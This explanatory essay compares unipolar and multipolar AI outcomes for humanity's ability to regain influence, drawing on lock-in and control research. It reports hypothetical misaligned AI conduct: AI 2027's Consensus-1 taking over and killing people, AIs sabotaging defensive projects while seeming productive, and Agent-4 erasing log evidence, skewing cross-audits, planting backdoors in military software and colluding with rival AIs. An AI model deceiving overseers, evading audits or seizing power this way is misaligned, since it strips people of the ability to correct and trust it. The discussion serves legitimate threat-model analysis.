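# Whether a world of many AI powers is more recoverable than a world ruled by one

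## What "one power", "many powers" and "recovery" mean

In the study of advanced artificial intelligence, polarity is the number of actors that hold decisive power once AI systems do most of the work on which power depends. The term comes from international relations, where scholars call a world with one centre of power unipolar, a world with two bipolar and a world with more than two multipolar. Writers on AI usually use the terms more loosely and group bipolar and multipolar worlds together, as does the entry on polarity (2021) at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

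The number of AI powers matters because some people worry that humans will lose influence over their own future to AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The scenarios in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also range from a single AI system to many, and in some of them humans give up control passively, without a struggle. Humans might find it easier to win influence back from one dominant power or from several that compete, and the answer depends on what counts as one power, many powers and recovery.

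### One power and many powers

An AI power is any actor whose strength depends on advanced AI: a state, a company, or an AI system acting for itself. In a unipolar outcome, one AI system, or one group commanding AI, holds decisive power over all others. In a multipolar outcome, several AI systems or groups hold power and none can dominate the rest. *The polarity problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, makes this distinction for superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people. Either one superintelligence shapes the future, or several do so through cooperation and conflict.

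The line can also run between states. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine", on which the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains a lead so large that it can neutralise its opponents' defences cheaply and stop them from catching up. The literature calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Believers in the doctrine expect the operators to stay in command of their AI, so the one power would be a government or a company. If the operators lost command, the one power would be the AI system itself. How many powers there are and who directs them are therefore separate matters, and they give four combinations: one or many, human-directed or misaligned. (A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would not accept.)

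"Singleton" is a stricter term than "unipolar". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for any world order with "a single decision-making agency" at the top. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligence that most inhabitants would hardly notice from day to day. Independent agents with quite different goals can live inside a singleton, as they do in a liberal democracy. A world government is not a singleton if independent space colonies lie within reach of Earth.

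Bostrom also counts a world as having one power if all its advanced cultures have come to accept fundamentally the same values, because those cultures and their shared values together form an agency in his broad sense. So the number of AI systems can differ from the number of powers. A million copies of one model that all pursue the same goal, for example, are one power, however many data centres they run in.

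Whether a world has one power or many also depends on the level at which one counts. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century could shape the very long run, includes a case with no global hegemon in which individual countries use AI to lock in their own political order at home. That world is multipolar globally, but each citizen still faces a single power, and any help that rivalry brings has to come from abroad.

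No sharp line separates "one power" from "many powers". *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a blog essay, describes a scale from a singleton, through an "AI-oligopoly" of a few AIs in a semi-stable balance, to a "fully diluted" world of almost countless AIs. Where a world falls depends on both the number of rivals and whether the strongest power can remove them. Suppose one state owns 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, while two smaller states own the rest and keep nuclear weapons that the large one cannot disarm. The outcome is multipolar despite the large state's share, because it cannot remove the others. If it learned to disarm them, the outcome would become unipolar even if the shares stayed the same.

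Outcomes can also change type over time. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on AI and the balance between nations, uses "unipolar" and "multipolar" for stable end states that follow an unstable period of rapid shifts in national power. Other writers use "multipolar" for any moment at which several powers exist, which does not imply that the rivalry will last.

### What counts as recovery

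Existing definitions of loss of control differ on whether humans can get control back. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares definitions from laws, expert statements and research papers. It finds that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible, whereas the 2025 editions of the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus suggest that no clear path back exists. The playbook's own scheme ranks events by severity (how many people suffer, and how much) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The most extreme category is "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and maximally severe, such as human extinction. The category below it is "bounded" loss of control, which people can still contain, perhaps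 at great cost.

Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their scheme because of its uncertain nature, yet the number of AI powers could make the most difference in a future where people live on without influence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) does allow for such a future. It says that even if regaining control is impossible, the result may be a permanent dystopia or the complete and permanent marginalisation of humanity rather than extinction.

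A loss of influence is recoverable if humans still exist, have a realistic means of regaining influence, and can use that means before it disappears.

The tests of survival and of realistic means follow *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which calls humanity permanently disempowered when it has lost both its meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic mechanism for restoring it. Meaningful influence is the practical ability, exercised through institutions, to shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. It does not require people to supervise every machine. A large, healthy and prosperous population could permanently lack this influence.

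Sienicki and Sienicki also measure human agency at a given time, from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), separately from the probability of avoiding permanent loss. A people at 0.1 today may therefore have better prospects than a people at 0.8. Failure to recover by some date does not prove that a loss is permanent. Even a century of rule by one AI power would be weak evidence of permanence without an explanation of why recovery would remain out of reach.

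The time test rules out cases that pass the other tests. Suppose rival AI powers fight, and for six weeks each of them badly needs the ports and power stations that humans still run. Humans then have a real means of recovery, but if governments take three months to agree on what to demand, they will miss the chance to use it.

One can write the three tests as a chain of conditional probabilities:

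P(recovery) = P(S) × P(M | S) × P(T | S, M)

Here S is the event that humans survive, M that they have a realistic means of regaining influence, and T that they use it in time. An argument about only one of these factors settles little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that under a single power the probability of survival is 0.95, of a realistic means 0.1, and of timely use 0.5. The product is about 4.8%. Suppose that with several competing powers, survival falls to 0.7, because people die in the crossfire, while the chance of a realistic means rises to 0.4. If the chance of timely use is 0.25, the product is 7%, and recovery is more likely than under a single power. If it is 0.15, because competing AI systems move faster, the product is 4.2%, and recovery is less likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who favour multipolar outcomes, concede that humanity could end up as a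 "civilian casualty" in a long conflict between AIs.

Recovery also requires influence to return to people broadly. If a dozen officials seize command of an AI system and rule everyone else with it, some humans have regained influence but nearly all have not, and calling that a recovery would make the term too broad to be useful. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows how such a split can arise. The paper defines leverage as what humans can withhold from AI systems, or the losses they can impose on them, if cooperation fails. In its model, leverage belongs to whoever controls something that the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as chips, and the rest of the population depends on how that group treats it.

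### Change without recovery

Recovery means that power returns to humans. A world can keep changing, and power can change hands, without that happening. People who hope for a multipolar world often blur these differences when they assume that it would keep changing and could therefore be put right.

Colonial history shows the difference between change and recovery. Under German rule, railways and plantations transformed Kamerun, in central Africa, but its people had no say. British and French forces drove the Germans out during the First World War and divided the territory. The inhabitants of the French part, much the larger one, regained power only with independence in 1960. Much had changed in the some forty years since the Germans left, partly because of rivalry between empires.

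A world of several AI powers could stay at the stage of the partition indefinitely. Economies would boom and crash, alliances would form and dissolve, one AI system would absorb another, and humans would have no more influence at the end than at the start. Bostrom lists the processes that limit the damage when one state among many goes wrong: others overtake it or invade it, its people emigrate, foreign technology filters in, and more flourishing societies inspire reform. He adds that these mechanisms "would not operate in a bad singleton", which is a strong point against having only one power. But they work by replacing or reforming a bad ruler, and in the past the successors were human. If the contenders are misaligned AI systems, an invader has no particular reason to hand the conquered territory back to the people living there. A struggle for power might give humans a period in which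 some contender needs them, but all three tests would still apply to whether they could turn it into lasting influence.

### Lock-in and the commitment problem

Lock-in is the usual word for a future that has lost its openness. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a study of whether AI could make institutions last for millions of years, defines it for a particular feature of the long-run future. A feature is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and significantly less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. Human extinction meets this definition. So does a case with no ruler, in which many independent groups send colonising waves into space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible.

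Because the definition applies to one feature at a time, a world can be open in one respect and closed in another. If five AI powers contend without end and nobody can predict which will lead in a thousand years, the leader's identity is not locked in. But if humans lead in none of the likely futures, their exclusion is locked in. Forethought similarly allows that society can settle into a narrow range of trajectories that are themselves dynamic, such as boom-and-bust cycles. The essay also describes how such a rivalry between powers could become permanent under defence-dominance, where holding a position takes far fewer resources than seizing it. Under a single power, the standard example of lock-in is a constitution that AI systems enforce indefinitely.

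Finnveden and colleagues considered an older definition of lock-in from the philosopher Toby Ord, on which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. They set it aside because it requires specifying who has the ability to change them, which is awkward if the world contains beings created to dislike change. Any account of recovery has to specify this, because what matters there is the ability of humans in particular. Lock-in is about how predictable the future has become, while recoverability is about what humans can still do about it, and a world can have both. For example, a world with permanent lock-in of democratic voting by humans would be highly predictable in that respect, and humans would be in charge of it.

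A second idea, the commitment problem, explains why humans may fail to bargain their way back even when a bargain would suit everyone. In a commitment problem, a deal fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot credibly promise not to. Suppose a cheesemaker wants to teach her recipe to an assistant in return for a share of his future sales. Once he knows the recipe, he can open his own shop and pay her nothing, so she keeps it to herself, and both lose money they could have made.

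Mohseni, drawing on the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, compares humans to the cheesemaker. A side that is losing strength may prefer to act while it still can, even if both sides would be better off with a deal they were sure to keep. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a possible remedy in which parties who distrust each other jointly design AI systems whose goal is to uphold their compromise, and arm those systems to enforce it. Humans would have to secure such an arrangement early because, as Mohseni points out, once they had lost influence they would have to bargain with the stronger side over its terms.

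### Four positions on which loss is easier to undo

On one view, rule by a single AI power is the loss the world is least likely to recover from. Bostrom thinks a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop challengers from emerging within it.

Others hold that rivalry among AIs leaves opportunities for humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single winner would then have a 10% chance of being on humanity's side, whereas in a large population of AIs about a tenth would be. Even with few allies, humans may gain some influence inside coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this judgement tentative, and frequent, persistent conflict among the AIs could overturn it.

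A third group thinks that competition itself prevents recovery. Andrew Critch expressed this worry in the title of a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, which is listed on LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* page. Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a related argument in 2025. In Mohseni's summary, states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and automation ends that reliance.

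Mohseni thinks human leverage matters more than the number of AI powers. AIs that compete for human cooperation may offer more for it, but never more than it is worth to them, and its value to them shrinks towards zero as they stop needing people.

Someone can hold several of these views at once, believing for example that a singleton would last and that rivalry would leave humans no better placed. The disagreements come from different assumptions. The effect of one rival's victory on humans depends on whether the rivals take orders from people or pursue their own goals. The one-in-ten argument holds only if varied AI values produce a protector that does not strike a deal with the other AIs at humanity's expense. The case for fearing competition depends on how much humans can keep while AI systems undercut them. Anyone who counts on openings must suppose that humans can decide quickly enough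 and find an AI power they can switch off or bargain with. The length of the rivalry matters to every position, because if it ends in a singleton, humans will have to regain from a single power whatever they have not recovered by then.

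## Why rule by a single AI power is expected to last

Every past regime eventually fell or changed, which counts against Bostrom's idea that a singleton might be perpetually stable. People who share his expectation answer that regimes fell for a few identifiable reasons, and that advanced AI could remove each of them. Finnveden and colleagues make this argument most fully in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

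### What has brought regimes down

Foreign intervention is the most obvious cause of a regime's fall. Foreign armies ended Hitler's Reich after twelve years, and the Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. Other countries can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they saw richer and happier societies elsewhere. If one power ruled the whole world, no foreign country could invade it or show its people a better way to live.

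Rulers also grow old and die, and their successors may want something different. Scholars disagree about how much this matters. Caplan sees an 80% chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg of Oxford University, reported by Finnveden and colleagues, indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

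The historical record is closer to Sandberg's view. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, the political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor report on all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases, and five years later in 76%. After other kinds of leadership change, such as coups and revolts, the figures were 43% and 32%. But a regime can outlive its leader and still change course. The Soviet Communist Party kept power for 38 years after Stalin's death, yet within three years his successor had denounced him. Immortal rulers would mainly end this slower change in a regime's goals.

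New technology can shift a society's values too. Agriculture led people to live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such shifts would stop at technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has invented every major technology. Finnveden and colleagues think new technology could cease to threaten rulers much earlier. An invention topples rulers when rival groups are close enough in strength for a small advantage to matter, and a coalition that already commands any number of loyal AI systems would have no such rivals.

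Rebellion is the remaining cause of regime breakdown and may be the most important. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) dates more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016 and records how each one ended. Coups by soldiers or other insiders were the most common ending, but they have become rarer. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street* gives figures up to 2012 in which coups fall from as much as half of all removals of autocrats in the 1960s and 1970s to less than a tenth, while the share of revolts rises from 4% to 12% after the Cold War.

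Coups need insiders who change sides, and revolts often succeed because the security forces stand back. Machines that shared the ruler's goal would not change sides or stand back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, similarly argues that no regime can be sure its human supporters will never waver, but that permanent loyalty would be much easier to secure from AI supporters. A general strike would also achieve little, because AI systems would already be doing all the work the regime needed to survive.

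### How a goal could survive for millions of years

A regime that nobody can overthrow may still change its goals, so the argument also needs a reason to expect those goals to stay fixed. People have mostly passed on their values through speech and writing, and a great deal is lost that way. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a dilemma that a new technology has created. An AGI, however, could talk with an institution's founders at length, learn how they would judge many hard cases, and be stored as a complete mind for later generations to consult.

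Hardware faults would slowly corrupt a single stored copy. Keeping several copies and using the majority value of each bit remedies this. If each copy of a bit has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping before the next check, the majority is wrong about 3 times in a million with three copies and about once in 100 million with five. The error rate falls exponentially as the number of copies rises, while the resources needed grow slowly. With this kind of correction, a computation of *w* steps takes a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*.

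An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also spread its copies around the world. If it kept copies at five sites, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction on any given day, and could rebuild a lost site within a day, the chance of losing all five on the same day would be 10⁻¹⁵. That adds up to about one in 2.7 million over a million years. This calculation assumes that the sites fail independently. A worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could hit several sites at once, and Finnveden and colleagues accept that either could destroy the institution.

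Perfect storage would not guarantee that a working AI stays loyal, because an AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change what it wants. One proposed solution is for the institution to start a fresh copy of the original system whenever a difficult decision comes up, and brief it on the facts. The copy would have had no time to drift. Since a briefing can be slanted, the institution would start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them debate. If the verdict depended on the order, the institution would know that something had gone wrong.

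For everyday work, the institution would reset its AI systems often, and copies that had learned less would supervise those that needed long experience. The supervisors would only have to notice when an action might be catastrophic, not follow every detail of a job. The institution would also run its systems through simulated crises to see which side they took. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that these tests could miss an AI that behaved well until it saw something no tester could have shown it, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. They suggest extra supervision whenever such an input appears, and tools that let supervisors read the AI's internal computations.

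MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's essay on path-dependence, uses these ideas to describe how an AGI could enforce a constitution. A dominant power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would give this AGI authority over the police and the army, whose robots would consult it when in doubt. It would also store the AGI's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) in several places, and reload the original from time to time to check the systems then in charge. In the United States, this would be like asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they had meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Countries could bind themselves to treaties in a similar way.

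The ruling power would control everyone else through AI surveillance. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more cost about $10 an hour. At that price, an AI watching each of the world's 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After a hundredfold fall, the cost would be $7 trillion a year, and AGI would probably have made the economy much larger.

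Finnveden and colleagues think that, to stay in power, a dominant power might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival military, and from leaving for parts of space beyond its control. They worry most about hacking, because a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to a single attack that a divided one would survive.

### What the argument claims

*AGI and Lock-in* makes three claims, all assuming that AGI exists. First, it will be possible to preserve detailed statements of values far into the future without losing information. Second, with enough investment, it will be feasible to build AGI-based institutions that, with high probability, pursue those values competently until an outside force stops them or the values themselves require them to stop. Third, if the great majority of the world's economic and military powers jointly founded such an institution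 and armed it against outside threats, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a single AI power could keep control for a few million years on Earth, because an institution willing to stagnate could refuse almost any change that threatened it. Toby Ord estimates the natural risk of human extinction or permanent collapse at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would compound to roughly 63% over a million years. But an AI civilisation could survive the disasters that are worst for humans, since it would not catch diseases or depend on crops and sunlight. Over billions of years it might meet aliens as strong as itself, which Finnveden and colleagues consider the most likely way for a locked-in order to end.

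They argue only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will probably build one, and they allow that almost nobody may want one that its own founders could not change later. They also assume that its builders have solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals. Alignment would be easier than usual in this case, since the AI would only have to match human abilities and the dominant power could ban any competitors.

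The argument for permanence is best developed for a human government or company that controls its AI, and it does not cover a misaligned AI ruler. Such a ruler could use most of the same methods, and exact copies of it would start with the same goals, but it would face its own alignment problem whenever it built a more capable successor.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruling group could secure lasting power in stages, without having the means to last a million years at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably keep power for 10 years. In that time they make it very likely that they will keep it for another 20, and they use those 20 years to secure a further 40. He uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for this process, in which each period of security is long enough to prepare a longer one.

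How long the group's rule would last depends on its risk of losing power in each period. With a constant 5% risk, the group would not be more likely than not to have lost power until the fourteenth period. Because the periods double in length, more than 80,000 years would have passed by then. If the risk halved each period (5%, then 2.5%, and so on), the group would have about a 90% chance of never losing power. Permanent rule in the example therefore requires the risk to keep falling, though the difference would hardly matter to the people living under it.

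Entrenchment can also begin without anyone planning a permanent regime. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a ruling group could spread the cost over time, develop the technology gradually and decide later what to make permanent. It would have selfish reasons to begin, because AGI could cause so much upheaval within a few years that leaders might need unusual stability just to keep power for their own lifetimes. The point of no return could therefore come long before the technology for permanent rule exists. Humans would have their best chance of recovery in the early years, while the new power still depended on them and before most people had reason to think the arrangement was permanent.

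### Ways in which it might still end

MacAskill thinks a dictator is unlikely to adopt better values through reflection or choose to give up power, though he accepts that either could happen. One reason is that moral progress often comes from open debate, and a dictator never has to hear an opposing view. People who fight their way to absolute power are also more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. Even decent rulers might keep power, because giving it up could seem reckless if fascists might take over later.

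Incumbents have often changed their own regimes, which offers some hope that a single AI power might do the same. Djuve and colleagues find that such changes, which include moves from monarchy to republic and colonial transfers to self-rule, were about as common as military coups. But some of those rulers gave way because they feared a revolution, and a power with uncontested dominance would have no such fear.

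People might also regain influence if the ruling institution cared about their wishes. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that wants to keep power, obey its population and leave people's beliefs alone. If a new technology led the population to want a different government, the institution would have to give up one of these aims. Whether people regained influence would depend on which aim it valued least.

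AI goals might also drift in spite of the precautions. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this part of their case than the rest, and say they cannot rule out every source of drift. Majority votes remove random errors, but every copy could fall for the same persuasive bad argument. As an extremely cautious fallback, they suggest that the institution could keep its AI systems away from troublesome arguments, halt philosophy altogether and, if necessary, halt technology too. This might work, but many rulers would refuse to give up so much. Drift would not necessarily help humans either, since the AI could end up caring about them less.

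A single AI power's copies or factions might turn against each other. Digital copies of a human mind could come into conflict because each would care about its own happiness. This is a weakness in MacAskill's example of a Stalin who fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Finnveden and colleagues would instead design new AI systems that all share one goal, and let a central body settle disputes about what that goal means. Colonies too far apart to consult each other would carry the same procedure for resolving differences. If all this failed, the single power would split into several, and humans might or might not do better than under one.

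*Will World Government Rot?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, gives a broader reason to doubt that such rule would last. Software, legal systems, firms and empires tend to become more tangled and rigid with age, and competition normally replaces them with newer ones. A world government would have no competitors, so it might decay. Hanson presents this as a risk to investigate, not a proven law. Storing the original design would help, because the government could return to it, although the world would have changed in the meantime. Decay also would not automatically return power to humans, who might be too weak to overthrow even a decaying ruler.

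In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson argues that a world government of the kinds that exist today probably would not last long, but that a far more competent one, with the goal of preserving itself and keeping its residents content, might block every rival while humanity shrank comfortably towards extinction. He has in mind futarchy, his proposal to choose policies using betting markets on their results, but the same concern applies to any very capable ruler.

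### A good singleton would last too

The methods that could keep a tyranny in place could equally protect human rights or democracy, and Finnveden and colleagues think that some stability may be necessary to stop bad values from ever taking over. This is why some people accept the gamble on a single power. Someone who thinks the most likely winner has a 70% chance of ruling well might prefer those odds to an endless contest, especially since a bad division of power among many rivals could also become permanent if defence were much easier than attack. But that would leave a 30% chance of bad rule that humans could probably never reverse.

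An institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would make the gamble less stark, because humans could correct the institution without overthrowing it. They would need to write that provision into its goals at the beginning, while they still had some say over them.

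## The case that rivalry among AI powers keeps openings for humans

A single AI power could last indefinitely because nobody outside it would be strong enough to stop it. People who prefer a world of several AI powers want there always to be someone strong enough to stop any one of them. They expect each power to have its own reasons for holding the others back, even if none of them is kind, and this might give humans room to recover what they had lost.

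Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, bases this case on defensive technology in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein base it on coalitions. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on secure and decentralised AI, begins with the dangers of putting one organisation in charge of everything.

### Defences from the second-strongest AI

Buterin was replying to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the worse of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and pursues its own goals. In mid-2030 it quietly infects most people with biological weapons, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's abilities stay roughly where they were.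 If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit buildings with air filters, ultraviolet lamps and sensors by then.

Buterin estimates that cleaner air might cut the transmission of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, transmission falls 18-fold. A person with measles infects roughly 15 others in a population without immunity, so the average would drop to about 0.8 and an outbreak would die out. But his range for the total reduction starts at tenfold, which would leave the measles figure at 1.5, so the disease would still spread. An AI might also design something more contagious than measles.

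Imperfect defences could be enough for Buterin's argument, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI with a lot to lose. If peace would give such an AI 80% of what total victory would, and a failed attack would leave it with nothing, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80%. Defences that lowered that chance from 99% to 70% would therefore deter it. Deterrence works less well on an AI that is losing ground. If it expected to end up with only 5% of what victory would give it, it would gain on average from an attack with a 10% chance of success. A contest among several AIs is likely to leave some of them in that position.

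The argument holds only if Consensus-1 cannot hack everyone's defences at once, cannot persuade people that they need no defences, and does not control all the local authorities, human or AI, that run physical security. Buterin thinks that defenders will eventually have the advantage in hacking, because developers with good bug-finding AI could remove the flaws in their software before releasing it. To help people resist persuasion, he wants them to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and can analyse what a stronger AI tells them. Politicians, officials and programmers would need it most urgently.

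Buterin concludes that building one AI hegemon and trusting it to be aligned may make the world less safe, because people would have no countermeasures if it turned out to be misaligned. He wants AI capabilities to spread widely enough to keep a balance of power, and he opposes general hostility to open-weight models. He also wants to slow the arrival of superintelligence, possibly through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He calls both his own arguments and the scenario he criticises speculative.

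### Who would build the defences

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) agrees with Buterin about the danger of a single hegemon and about open models, but disagrees about where a trustworthy second-strongest AI would come from. In the bad ending of *AI 2027*, nobody learns in time how to make AIs loyal to people. Kokotajlo imagines that the leading companies absorb their competitors or drive them out of business in 2028, so that misaligned AIs working together develop almost all new technology. These AIs would sabotage any vaccine, filter or personal assistant that threatened their plans.

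The researcher Tom Davidson replied to Kokotajlo that sabotage is risky for the AI. If it failed to produce a defence it should have been able to produce, its developers might notice and retrain it, perhaps removing the misalignment. Kokotajlo thought an AI could easily avoid this by running plenty of impressive defensive projects and leaving out the few that would work. He compared it to OpenAI, which in his view does little to develop rules that would limit its own power. People disagree about whether it should, so the omission does not convince them that the company has bad intentions.

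Davidson then proposed that a company test its AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts separately for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo answered that outside experts could make such a list for OpenAI too, and that nobody would raise an outcry if OpenAI was pursuing none of their ten best ideas. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, thought the comparison unfair because a few non-profits have little power over OpenAI, while a company has a great deal of power over its own AI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose whole staff distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining leaders who trusted it. Davidson thought a real company was unlikely to make so much effort.

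The value of Davidson's test therefore depends on whether the people in charge are suspicious before they have proof. The test can reveal a missing project, but it can't reveal one that the AI has done slightly badly, such as a sensor that overlooks one particular virus. To find that fault, people would probably need a second AI with a separate origin. Abram Demski, another participant in the discussion, doubts that competition would supply one. Even hundreds of companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so the AIs might share the same faults.

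Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, doubted that anyone would build defences in advance. He asked why nobody had an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why companies had not built one before the problem appeared.

Time is another difficulty. Kokotajlo fears that defenders even six months behind would lose, although Davidson disagrees. Kokotajlo also points out that France could protect its power grid from superhuman hackers and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China. Good defences would help people survive, but recovery would also require some other way to regain influence.

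### Rivals that expose each other

A rival AI could also help humans by finding out what another AI is hiding. The Foresight Institute's *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single organisation would put fewer resources into attacking and testing its own systems than an ecosystem of competitors would, so an AI could deceive it more easily. Davidson adds that if just one misaligned faction sided with humans, it could inform on all the others.

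In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario from early 2026, the American president orders two leading AIs, the aligned Elara-3 and the secretly misaligned Agent-4, to audit each other. In a week they carry out hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its logs, and it draws attention to whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's record. The scientists who read the results find them ambiguous.

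The president shuts Agent-4 down anyway, because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. In China, where an AI allied with Agent-4 helps to interpret the same report, most experts remain uncertain but lean towards trusting it. The two governments interpret the report differently because different AIs are advising them.

The scenario makes its assumptions easy to see, but it is not evidence that events would go this way. It assumes that the rivals are not colluding and that human judges can act sensibly on accusations they cannot fully check. The scenario's author thinks honest AIs have an advantage because a false story eventually contradicts the facts. That advantage would matter less if the dishonest AI needed only a few weeks to get beyond human control.

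### Changing protector and surviving a failure

If there are several AI powers, people can leave one that treats them badly. They might move to another power's territory or switch to another company's AI, and the threat of leaving might be enough to get them better treatment. Foresight hopes that personal AI assistants will search for good deals around the clock, negotiate the terms and help enforce them. Such assistants would also make it easier for people to change providers.

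People can switch powers only if they are able to leave their current one and another will take them. A town whose water, police and payments all run on one supplier's AI would find it very hard to change suppliers. Buterin warns that governments may "get lazy" and all rely on Palantir, the American data company, instead of combining local and open-source technology. Other powers also need a reason to accept newcomers, and a power whose robots already did every job would gain little from attracting more people.

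If there are several AI powers, a coup or accident in one need not decide everyone's future. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists what could go wrong with only one power. Thieves and extortionists would all have the same target, and the most ruthless people would compete to run it. Rival states, some with nuclear weapons, might even attack to prevent a takeover they expected.

Foresight's model for a safer arrangement is seL4, a small and highly secure operating-system core. Each program that runs on it can use only the memory and other resources for which it has explicit permission, and mathematicians can prove that this isolation holds. A hacker who breaks into one program gains access to little else. AI powers are much harder to isolate, because they all share one planet. As Foresight acknowledges, the spread of AI tools for biotechnology and hacking could let many actors launch attacks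 that threaten civilisation. One power among ten could release a plague that killed everybody, even if the other nine were still in good order.

### Payment for allies

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humans to small states in an alliance, assuming that stronger powers will sometimes need their help. Suppose strength adds up, and one AI power has 48% of the world's total, another has 42%, and humans have 10%. Any two can outweigh the third, so either AI could win by allying with humans. The humans' 10% is then as useful to a partner as the larger AI's 48%. If the larger AI grows to 55%, however, it can beat the other two together, and neither AI has a reason to seek human help. Humans therefore gain from a close contest even when they are weak. A reader's comment on Foresight's essay makes a similar point about two warring superintelligences, neither of which people could defeat alone.

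The two AIs could also combine against the humans, with 90% of the total. The coalition argument therefore assumes that at least one AI would rather partner with the humans than with the other AI. It might, because a weaker partner may accept a smaller share and is less dangerous afterwards.

In the AI Futures Project scenario, the United States and Agent-4, an escaped AI, compete for allies. Agent-4 offers its services to dozens of governments. The United States responds by setting aside 15% of its AI computing capacity for countries that let American inspectors check their data centres for Agent-4, and it gives its closest allies votes on some of the most important decisions. More than a dozen countries refuse because the offer would leave them dependent on the United States. Many of them put Agent-4 in charge of targeting for drones and missiles, and Agent-4 hides backdoors in the military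 software of the others. It later abandons its hosts in a settlement with the other AIs. Rivals may well make generous offers, but these do not help people who cannot tell whether the offers will last.

### The Iroquois between Britain and France

The Haudenosaunee, whom Europeans called the Iroquois, were a confederacy of six nations in what is now upstate New York, between French Canada and the British colonies. From 1701 their policy was to stay neutral in the wars between the two empires. They often played the English and French off against each other in treaty councils to keep colonists away from important homelands, according to World History Commons' *Analyzing Treaties between the Iroquois Confederacy and the English Colonies*.

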